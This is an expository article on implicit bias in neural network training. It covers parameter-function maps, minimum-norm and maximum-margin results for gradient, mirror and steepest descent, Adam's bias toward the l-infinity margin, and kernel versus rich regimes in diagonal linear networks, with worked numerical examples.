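# Function-space and parameter-space views of implicit bias in neural network training

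## What does it mean for training to prefer one solution?

Implicit bias is the preference of a training procedure for some solutions over others when all of them fit the training data and the training objective does not specify that preference. "Preference" here means only that the procedure regularly ends at certain solutions and rarely or never at others. Researchers study implicit bias mainly because neural networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples often predict well on new data, which older learning theory gives little reason to expect.

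### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights, or parameters. We stack them into one vector θ and write the output as f(x; θ). The network contains layers of neurons, also called units. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

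Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ). For n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with numerical targets, a standard loss is the mean squared error, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which is cheaper and adds noise. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a short survey of the field, notes that many theorems concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse.

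Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight and gradient of a training run. They still see training as hard to understand because the architecture, data, objective and learning rule interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways.

### Many ways to fit the same data

A model is overparameterized when it has more weights than training examples. Such a model can usually fit its data exactly, and there is rarely only one way to do so. A weight setting or function that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution.

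Training data can leave the solution undetermined even for a linear predictor. Suppose the predictor is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (102, −100). On the new input (1, 0), these three predictors output 1, 2 and 102. The predictors (1, 1) and (2, 0) agree only on inputs whose two coordinates are equal. The training example gives no reason to prefer one perfectly fitting pair over another, but a training run that fits the example still ends at a particular pair.

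Large networks have the same freedom on a much bigger scale, as a famous experiment with random labels illustrates. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the 50,000-image training set of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, with a random one and trained a network of 1,649,402 weights on it. The network reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, about chance. When trained on the true labels with every explicit regularizer switched off, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

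A network that can fit any labelling can also fit the true training labels together with wrong labels on held-out test images. Bad interpolating solutions therefore exist for real data too, but ordinary training somehow does not end at them. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) had already encountered this puzzle in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, when they varied the width of networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden neurons were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more. They concluded that optimization favoured solutions of low complexity, since the vast majority of perfect fits "would horribly overfit". They did not measure that majority, and the work on parameter-space volume disputes the claim. Their other observation has held up better. Batch conjugate gradient, which is not stochastic, behaved almost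 identically to SGD, so the noise in SGD could not be the full explanation.

### Explicit and implicit regularization

Explicit regularization adds a preference for certain solutions to the training objective. Weight decay, the standard example, amounts to minimizing L(θ) + λ‖θ‖² instead of L(θ), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. With implicit bias, the objective is L(θ) alone. All exact fits have zero loss, so any preference among them comes from elsewhere in the training procedure.

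In the best case, theorists can say exactly which zero-loss solution training selects. For problems with numerical targets, Vardi describes the goal as finding a function R such that, whenever training reaches zero loss, it reaches the weight setting with the smallest R(θ) among all settings with L(θ) = 0. Training then behaves as if it included a penalty that no one explicitly added. Montúfar's lecture slides, *Implicit Biases* (2024), list the loss, the optimization algorithm, the model and its parametrization, the learning rate, the initialization and the batch size as possible influences on R. Implicit bias is thus a property of the whole training set-up, and "the implicit bias of gradient descent" is shorthand that leaves most of that set-up unstated.

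Explicit penalties seem to contribute less to generalization than one might guess. When Zhang and colleagues switched weight decay on for the network described above, test accuracy rose from 85.75% to 86.03%. Several of their networks could still fit random labels with weight decay on. Implicit regularization is harder to characterize in realistic networks. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, observe that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings such as shallow or linear networks, and they propose measuring the effect instead. Their method compares the weight updates made during training with those the loss gradient alone would produce, then fits a penalty that would account for the difference. For gradient descent with early stopping, the method recovers the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts.

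Knowing how training chooses among solutions doesn't fully explain why the chosen solution predicts well. Vardi is fairly optimistic about the linear case, where training picks a small-norm solution and standard theorems bound the error of small-norm predictors. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are more sceptical about the general pattern of argument. They point out that classical theory proves that a learner choosing from a simple *class* of models will probably generalize, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* model that training selects. They know of no theorem that links this second kind of simplicity to generalization. They object partly because it depends on how models are encoded, so changing the encoding can turn a model's short description into a long one.

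A small result from Zhang and colleagues supports the sceptics. They fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs, and took the solution of smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2%. When they first preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. Like any bias, a preference for small norm helps only when it suits the task. It may be a sensible way to choose between solutions within one representation of the data, but it does not rank solutions across representations.

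### Parameter space, function space and the map between them

So far "solution" has meant both a setting of the weights and the function those weights compute. This causes no ambiguity for the linear predictor, because each pair (w₁, w₂) gives a different function. In neural networks, however, different settings of the weights can compute the same function.

Parameter space is the set of all weight settings a model can take. Function space is the set of input-output functions, regardless of which weights represent them. The parameter-function map, θ ↦ f(·; θ), sends each weight setting to its function. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018), and the map is also called the realization map. It is many-to-one, even for a single ReLU neuron.

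Let the neuron have one input x, an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, so that it computes v·max(0, wx). Pick any number c above 0 and replace (v, w) with (v/c, cw). A positive factor passes straight through the ReLU, so

(v/c)·max(0, cwx) = (v/c)·c·max(0, wx) = v·max(0, wx).

The function has not changed at any input. With v = 3 and w = 2 the neuron computes 6x for positive x and zero otherwise, and so do the settings (0.3, 20) and (0.000003, 2,000,000). In the plane of all pairs (v, w), the settings that compute this function form one branch of the hyperbola vw = 6, which runs off to infinity at both ends. The weights can be as large as one likes while the function stays put. (A negative c would not work, since max(0, −z) is not −max(0, z).)

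Hidden neurons also have no natural order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's function, because the next layer adds the same terms in a different order. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes the redundancy of a layer of d neurons as d independent scaling factors and d! orderings, which means 3,628,800 orderings for a layer of ten neurons.

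Redundancy of this kind also occurs outside ReLU networks. Attention layers, a core component of the transformers behind today's language models, compare pairs of inputs through a product of two weight matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the other leaves the layer's output the same.

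Fitting the data would be ambiguous even without these symmetries, because many different functions fit it. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) counted the independent ways that small weight changes can change a network's function. They proved that, for every ReLU network whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide, the maximum count is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron's scaling factor removes one dimension, and reordering removes none because it is discrete. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had 1,209,866 parameters and a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, so its function can vary along up to 1,209,354 dimensions, about 0.04% fewer than the number of parameters. Implicit bias can act on the choice among the many weight settings that give the same function or on the choice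 among the many functions that fit the 50,000 images, but only the choice among functions affects predictions.

Grillo and Montúfar also constructed whole regions of parameter space in which no neuron is superfluous, yet one can vary the weights in ways other than rescaling and reordering without changing the function.

### Why neither space is enough

A network's predictions depend only on the function it computes, but the steps gradient descent takes also depend on its weights. Two weight settings that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions after one step on the same data. For example, we can train the neuron above on a single example, x = 1 with target 7, using the loss ½(f − 7)² and step size 0.01. The settings (3, 2) and (0.3, 20) compute the same function, and both output 6 on this example. One step takes (3, 2) to (3.02, 2.03), which raises the output to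 6.13. The same step takes (0.3, 20) to (0.5, 20.003), which raises the output to about 10, well past the target. The change in output is approximately the step size times (v² + w²) times the remaining error, and v² + w² is 13 at the first setting and about 400 at the second.

Comparing only the weights can make similar solutions look different. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different random starts lie far apart in parameter space yet express similar functions. Some of that distance may reflect only the order of the neurons. Training changes the parameters, but generalization depends on the function they produce, so we can draw conclusions about predictions from a theorem about the weights only after using the parameter-function map to work out what it implies for the function. Vardi observes that many known results describe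 the weights, and calls their meaning in function space a non-trivial question.

Those results concern norm, path, flatness, and volume. The norm is the length of the weight vector, and the smallest norm that can produce a given function acts as a penalty on that function. The path is the route the weights take from their initial values. It matters because gradient steps from a given start may be unable to reach some interpolating solutions. Flatness describes how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum, though rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function. Volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights land in a given set, such as all the weight settings that compute a particular function.

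## Which solution do gradient descent and mirror descent pick in a linear model?

A linear predictor ⟨b, x⟩ sums the features of x, weighted by the coefficients b. For this model, researchers can prove which solution training reaches, and some of the proofs take only a few lines.

The smallest interesting case has two coefficients, b₁ and b₂, and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The interpolating solutions are the points on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, including (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (5, 0).

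### Gradient descent and the smallest Euclidean norm

Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with the loss ½(b₁ + 2b₂ − 5)². The gradient is the error times the input, (b₁ + 2b₂ − 5)·(1, 2), so every step moves b along the direction (1, 2). With step size 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 1) and the second (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and the limit is (1, 2). Its length, √5 ≈ 2.24, is the smallest of any solution on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, while the solution (0, 2.5) has length 2.5.

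The same holds for any number of training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, as long as some b fits them all. The proof has two steps.

The chain rule gives ∇L(b) = Σ gᵢxᵢ, where the number gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th prediction. The gradient is therefore always in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Gradient descent starts at zero, which is in the span, and each step adds another element of the span, so the weights and their limit b* are in the span too.

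Second, suppose that b* fits the data, and let b be any other interpolating solution. Both give the same output on every training input, so ⟨b − b*, xᵢ⟩ = 0 for each i. Since b* is a weighted sum of the xᵢ, it follows that ⟨b − b*, b*⟩ = 0. The two vectors are perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖b‖² = ‖b*‖² + ‖b − b*‖²,

which is larger than ‖b*‖². So b* is the unique interpolating solution of smallest Euclidean norm.

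The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) turn this argument into a general method. The method is to find a condition that the weights satisfy throughout training, add the condition that the final loss is zero, and look for a constrained optimization problem whose first-order (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT) conditions are exactly these two. Here the problem is to minimize ½‖b‖² among all b that fit the data.

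The proof works for any loss that is smallest at one finite prediction, and the step size affects only whether the weights converge to a fit. The proof also covers SGD, because a step computed from a random batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch and so stays in the same span. If SGD converges to an interpolating solution, that solution is again b*. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, add that the usual forms of momentum, which reuse part of the previous step, also leave the limit unchanged when training starts at zero.

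The solution also depends on the starting point. From a nonzero start b₀, the weights move within b₀ plus the span, and the same argument shows that they reach the interpolating solution closest to b₀. In the example, a start at (2, 0) leads to (2.6, 1.2). The component of this start perpendicular to the training input is (1.6, −0.8). It has no effect on the training output and training never removes it, but it does affect predictions on other inputs.

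### Mirror descent

A gradient descent step from bₜ has an equivalent description: the new weights are the b that minimizes

η⟨∇L(bₜ), b⟩ + ½‖b − bₜ‖².

The first term favours moving against the gradient, and the second penalizes moving far. Mirror descent keeps the first term and changes how the second measures distance. It uses a potential ψ, a differentiable and strictly convex function (a bowl with no flat or straight stretches), and replaces half the squared distance with the Bregman divergence

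D(b, b′) = ψ(b) − ψ(b′) − ⟨∇ψ(b′), b − b′⟩.

This is the height of ψ at b above the plane tangent to ψ at b′. It is zero when b = b′ and positive otherwise, but it isn't a distance, because D(b, b′) and D(b′, b) usually differ. For ψ(b) = ½‖b‖², the divergence is ½‖b − b′‖², and mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent.

Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives the update

∇ψ(bₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(bₜ) − η∇L(bₜ).

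Mirror descent adds its gradient steps to the transformed vector ∇ψ(b) instead of to b. The steps are still weighted sums of the training inputs, so ∇ψ(b) − ∇ψ(b₀) stays in their span throughout training. From this, Gunasekar and colleagues derived the general result that if mirror descent converges to an interpolating solution b*, then b* minimizes the divergence D(b, b₀) from the starting point b₀ over all interpolating solutions b.

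They check the KKT conditions, but the Pythagorean argument also carries over. Writing out the three divergences shows that, for any b,

D(b, b₀) = D(b, b*) + D(b*, b₀) + ⟨∇ψ(b*) − ∇ψ(b₀), b − b*⟩.

If b fits the data, b − b* is perpendicular to every training input, so the last term is zero. Then D(b, b₀) is at least D(b*, b₀), with equality only when b = b*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes b* as the Bregman projection of b₀ onto the set of solutions that fit the data. When training starts at the minimum of ψ, b* is the solution in this set with the smallest ψ.

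The entropy potential, ψ(b) = Σ(bᵢ log bᵢ − bᵢ), is a standard alternative to the Euclidean potential and requires positive coefficients. Its gradient is the logarithm of each coefficient, so a step multiplies each coefficient by a factor, and small coefficients change slowly. If training on the example starts at (s, s), then at the limit log(b₁/s) and log(b₂/s) must be in the ratio 1 to 2, like the entries of the input, so b₁ = sz and b₂ = sz² for some z > 0. The constraint b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fixes z. Mirror descent reaches about (1.35, 1.82) from s = 1, (0.16, 2.42) from s = 0.01, and (0.002, 2.499) from s = 0.000001.

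As the starting values shrink toward zero, the limit approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values). This solution uses only b₂ because each unit of b₂ adds 2 to the output, while each unit of b₁ adds only 1. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, which rely on few features. Gradient descent has no such tendency and spreads the output over both coefficients.

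The result is less robust than the one for gradient descent because it depends on ∇ψ(b) staying in the translated span. When the potential is not quadratic, momentum added directly to b can move ∇ψ(b) out of that span. Gunasekar and colleagues show this with the entropy potential and the same input (1, 2), where momentum in a single early step is enough to make training converge to a different interpolating solution. Momentum added to ∇ψ(b) does not change the solution if training starts at the minimum of ψ.

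### Classification and the maximum margin

In classification, each label y is +1 or −1, and the predictor outputs the sign of ⟨b, x⟩. The score of an example is y⟨b, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−score)). Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some b gives every example a positive score. Doubling such a b doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite b minimizes the loss. As gradient descent drives the loss towards zero, the weights grow without limit.

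There is no final weight vector to describe, but the direction b/‖b‖ can still converge, and the direction alone decides the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the maximum-margin direction. The margin of b is its smallest score on the training data divided by ‖b‖. Geometrically, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Their theorem describes the weights after t steps as

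b(t) = b̂ log t + ρ(t),

where b̂ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Fixing the smallest score at 1 and making b as short as possible is the same as maximizing the margin, so this is a minimum-norm result too. The classifier b̂ was already well known as the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Unlike in regression, the limit doesn't depend on the start, nor on the step size if it is small enough.

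This happens because the logistic loss is nearly exp(−score) for large scores, so each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−score). If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second, and the ratio keeps growing as the weights grow. Eventually only the support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary, influence the direction. By then the weights have grown so much that the initial weights and early steps are negligible, so b points along a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Together with the condition that all other examples score higher, this is the KKT condition for the maximum margin.

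The argument holds only if the tail of the loss falls fast enough. If the loss fell like 1/score, an example with twice the score of another would still contribute a quarter as much to the gradient, however long training went on. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that gradient descent need not reach the maximum-margin direction under such heavy-tailed losses.

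### Why the direction converges so slowly

The shrinking gradient that makes the support vectors dominate also slows training. After t steps, the weights have length of order log t and the gradient is of order 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to only about log t. Soudry and colleagues showed that the training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the weights' direction falls only like 1/log t.

For example, suppose the input (1, 2) has label +1, the loss is exp(−score), and gradient flow starts at b = (2, 0). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). As in regression, the component (1.6, −0.8) of the starting point never changes, so the angle between b and (1, 2) can shrink only because the component of b along (1, 2) grows. The tangent of this angle is 4 divided by the score, and the score at time t is log(5t + e²).

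| Score | Loss | Training time | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 63° |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 4,400 | 22° |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 97 million | 11° |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 6° |

Halving the angle roughly squares the training time. In this example nobody would train long enough to get within 6 degrees.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The linear theory explains how the loss can rise while the error falls, since growing weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. But the theorem doesn't cover this network, and most of the improvement came before the network had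 fitted all its training labels. The validation error was already 9.1% by epoch 400, and it moved only from 8.92% to 8.9% between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when the training error was zero. These results are therefore weak evidence that a slowly growing margin reduced the error.

In simulations of logistic regression, gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction much earlier than the slow asymptotic rate suggests, as Bao (2026) points out in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. Let δ be one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and this direction, so δ = 0 means perfect alignment. The asymptotic theory gives a time of order exp(1/√δ) to reach error δ. Bao proves that early in training a time of order exp(exp(−δ)) is enough, up to constants that depend on the data, and gives a lower bound of the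 same form.

However, the guarantee only covers cosines up to a threshold. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the data have margin γ, this threshold is about γ in general and up to about √γ for favourable data. For a margin of 0.1, it is 0.32 at best, an angle of about 72 degrees. The time bound also has very large constants. For the same margin, the proof's explicit bound on the time needed to raise the cosine by 0.1 is larger than exp(10⁸⁰). The theorem therefore identifies a separate early phase of training and the form of its rate, but falls far short of explaining how quickly the simulated runs align.

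### Other ways of taking a step

Steepest descent and mirror descent generalize gradient descent in different ways. Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given size in a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the coefficient with the largest gradient entry. The ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value among the coefficients, gives sign descent, which changes all coefficients by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With small enough steps from (0, 0), the three methods end at different solutions of b₁ + 2b₂ = 5.

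| Method | Solution | Norm it makes smallest | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean, 2.24 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | ℓ1, 2.5 | 0 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | ℓ∞, 1.67 | 1.67 |

In regression, steepest descent does not always find the interpolating solution that is smallest in its own norm. It does here because a single example gives the gradient only one possible direction, up to sign. Gunasekar and colleagues tried steepest descent in another norm (ℓ4/3) on two examples with three coefficients. The limit changed with the step size, and even as the step size approached zero, it was not the solution of smallest norm.

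The guess is right for classification. They proved that, for separable data, the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin measured in that norm, whatever the starting point. If the input (1, 2) has the label +1, the maximum-margin directions in the three norms are the directions of the three solutions in the table. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) extends the margin result for mirror descent beyond the Euclidean norm to potentials that are multiplied by a fixed power of c when b is multiplied by c.

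Adam divides a running average of each coefficient's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam is close to sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin of a linear classifier. With suitable step sizes, the margin converges at a polynomial rate instead of a logarithmic one, because Adam's steps don't shrink along with the gradient.

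Their analysis leaves out a small constant ε that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. Earlier work kept the constant and found that Adam eventually maximizes the *Euclidean* margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows how both results can hold. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam behaves like sign descent, and its ℓ∞ margin comes close to the maximum. Once they are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. By then the weight vector is already long, so changing its direction takes a very long time.

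With step sizes that fall like 1/√t, the updates change after about log(1/ε)² steps, up to a constant. At the common default ε = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε)² is about 340. The number of steps needed to raise the Euclidean margin above what an ℓ∞-optimal classifier can achieve grows like a power of 1/ε. If the conditions for these results hold, a run of ordinary length should end much closer to the ℓ∞ solution, even though the limit is the Euclidean one.

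The results above assume that every step uses the whole training set. Batch size doesn't affect the limiting direction of gradient descent, but it does affect Adam's. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained on ten random points in 50 dimensions. Full-batch Adam converged to the ℓ∞ maximum-margin direction, but Adam with one example per step took a different direction, closer to the Euclidean one. The directions differ because one-example Adam's denominator averages the squared gradients of single examples, which is not the square of the average gradient. The paper also constructs datasets on which one-example Adam provably reaches the Euclidean maximum margin exactly. In these datasets all entries of an input have the same absolute value, so Adam scales every coefficient's update equally. In general, the norm for which one-example Adam maximizes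 the margin depends on the data. Sign descent with enough momentum remains biased toward the ℓ∞ direction at every batch size.

With more than two classes, the weights form a matrix, which allows other norms. One is the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that steepest descent in this norm, called spectral descent, maximizes the margin in the same norm.

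### The norm depends on the coordinates

For linear predictors the parameter-function map is one to one, whereas in neural networks different parameters can give the same function. But even in the linear case, the norm of the parameters depends on how we represent the inputs as well as on the function. Which interpolating solution has the smallest norm can therefore change with the representation.

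Suppose we measure the second feature in a unit twice as large. The training input (1, 2) becomes (1, 1), the target is still 5, and the constraint on the new coefficients is c₁ + c₂ = 5. Gradient descent from zero now ends at (2.5, 2.5). In the old unit, this predictor has coefficients (2.5, 1.25), whereas the earlier solution had (1, 2). On the input (1, 0), it predicts 2.5 instead of 1. The available functions, the data and the algorithm have not changed, but the solution has, because the earlier one has coefficients (1, 4) in the new unit, with length 4.12, while the new one has length 3.54. Gradient descent in the new unit is mirror descent in the old one, with potential ½(b₁² + 4b₂²).

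The same thing happens when we give a classifier a constant term, usually by appending a feature that always equals 1. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent then minimizes ‖b‖² plus the square of the constant term, whereas the standard SVM penalizes only ‖b‖². Appending 100 instead of 1 would make the penalty on the constant term 10,000 times weaker without changing which classifiers the model can express.

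Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment is a larger example of the same dependence, since a wavelet transform raised the smallest norm but lowered the test error. Gerbelot and colleagues generalize the point to neural networks. In many of their examples, the preference in parameter space is only for a small Euclidean norm, and the map from weights to functions determines which functions it favours.

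## How does the parametrization change the function that is learned?

Changing the unit of a feature rescales the gradient steps in its coefficient by a fixed factor. In a network with several layers, the rescaling depends on the current weights. Linear networks isolate this effect. They have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so they compute the same linear predictors ⟨b, x⟩ as a linear model and differ only in the formula that turns weights into coefficients.

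Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, trained three linear networks on the same regression problem. In the fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. In the diagonal network, each feature has its own chain of weights. The convolutional network slides a filter across the input. All three started with the same coefficients, but gradient descent took them to different interpolating solutions.

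### The chain rule and the tangent kernel

Let the coefficients b be a function of the weights θ, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of bᵢ with respect to θⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient in the weights is Jᵀ∇L(b), where ∇L(b) is the gradient in the coefficients. Gradient flow therefore moves the weights at the rate dθ/dt = −Jᵀ∇L(b). A small change dθ in the weights changes the coefficients by J dθ, so

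db/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(b).

If the weights are the coefficients, J is the identity matrix and training is ordinary gradient flow on the coefficients. For other parametrizations, JJᵀ stretches and turns the gradient. JJᵀ generally depends on the weights and not just on b, so we can describe training in terms of b alone only for some parametrizations.

JJᵀ is a form of the tangent kernel, which is also defined for nonlinear models:

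K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩,

with gradients taken in the weights. After a small gradient step on the example x′, the output at x changes in proportion to K(x, x′). For a linear predictor the gradient of the output is Jᵀx, so K(x, x′) = xᵀJJᵀx′. For the single ReLU neuron discussed earlier, K(1, 1) = v² + w², which is why one step changed its output so differently at two settings that computed the same function.

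### A diagonal network, solved exactly

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) found the exact solution for a two-layer diagonal network. Each coefficient has its own pair of weights, w₊ and w₋, and equals w₊² − w₋². The squares come from passing a feature through two layers with equal weights. The subtraction allows negative coefficients and lets training start with all coefficients at zero (b = 0) but nonzero weights. If all the weights were zero, the gradient would also be zero and the weights would never change.

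Suppose every weight starts at α > 0. For one coefficient, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to that coefficient. The chain rule gives

dw₊/dt = −2g·w₊ and dw₋/dt = 2g·w₋.

Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials: w₊ = α·exp(−2G) and w₋ = α·exp(2G), where G is the integral of g over the training time so far. Subtracting the squares gives

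b = α²(exp(−4G) − exp(4G)) = 2α²·sinh(−4G),

where sinh(s) = (exp(s) − exp(−s))/2. As before, ∇L(b) is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is its integral. At the end of training, then, bᵢ = 2α²·sinh(sᵢ), where the vector s is some weighted sum Σ νₙxₙ of the training inputs.

The next step is to work out what this solution minimizes. Suppose it minimizes a function Q(b) over all b that fit the data. The KKT conditions say that ∇Q(b) must be a weighted sum of the training inputs. We already have such a sum, s, and inverting the formula for bᵢ gives sᵢ = arcsinh(bᵢ/2α²). So we choose Q to have exactly these derivatives, and integration gives

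Q(b) = α² Σ q(bᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

This is the hypentropy function. It is strictly convex because arcsinh is increasing, so the point that meets the KKT conditions is the only minimizer. The proof doesn't use the values of νₙ, but it assumes that training reaches zero loss. In the terms of the last section, gradient flow on these weights is mirror descent on the coefficients, with potential Q and infinitely small steps.

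For small z, q(z) is approximately z²/4. When α is large, every bᵢ/α² is small, so Q is approximately Σ bᵢ²/(4α²), which the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm minimizes. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. When α is small, the term log(1/α²)·Σ|bᵢ| therefore dominates Q, and the minimizer of Q approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

In the running example, the only training input is (1, 2), so b₁ = 2α²·sinh(ν) and b₂ = 2α²·sinh(2ν). The constraint b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 then determines ν. The table also gives the diagonal entries of JJᵀ, which are 4(w₊² + w₋²) and set the learning rate of each coefficient.

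| Starting weight α | Solution (b₁, b₂) | Entries of JJᵀ at the start | Entries of JJᵀ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 800, 800 | 800, 800 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 8, 8 | 8.8, 11.4 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.63, 9.7 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 0.0008, 0.0008 | 0.063, 10 |

All four runs start from the same function, b = (0, 0), and fit the same example with the same algorithm, but their predictions on the input (1, 0) range from 1.00 to 0.016. The row for α = 0.1 matches the solution that mirror descent with the entropy potential reached when started from (0.01, 0.01), because each w₊² also starts at α² = 0.01 and grows exponentially.

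Later papers use the starting scale α to control the implicit bias. *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) assigns each α an effective exponent p to compare diagonal networks with explicit minimum-ℓp solutions. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) varies α to compare ℓ1-like with ℓ2-like regularization.

### The kernel regime and the rich regime

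With α = 10, the largest weight grows only from 10 to 10.05, and JJᵀ barely changes. Training then behaves as if the output were linear in the weights, with the initial gradient serving as a fixed set of features. In this setting, called the kernel regime, gradient flow reaches the interpolating function closest to the starting function, in a norm determined by the tangent kernel. Here the kernel starts as 8α²⟨x, x′⟩, so the norm is the Euclidean norm up to a constant. Woodworth and colleagues build on a result by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who showed that a large enough starting scale puts any homogeneous model in this regime, under technical conditions. Large width can also put a model in the kernel regime.

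With α = 0.01, training is in the rich regime, where the kernel changes with the data. The entry of JJᵀ for b₂ grows more than 12,000-fold, while the entry for b₁ grows about 80-fold. The coefficient that grows first changes faster as it grows, so it fits the example before the other has moved far from zero. No fixed kernel could produce this preference for a small ℓ1 norm, because a kernel's squared norm is always quadratic in the function and the squared ℓ1 norm is not.

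If the starting weights have different sizes, a large α leads to a weighted Euclidean norm that penalizes a coefficient less when its starting weights are larger. A small α still leads to the ordinary ℓ1 norm in this two-layer network.

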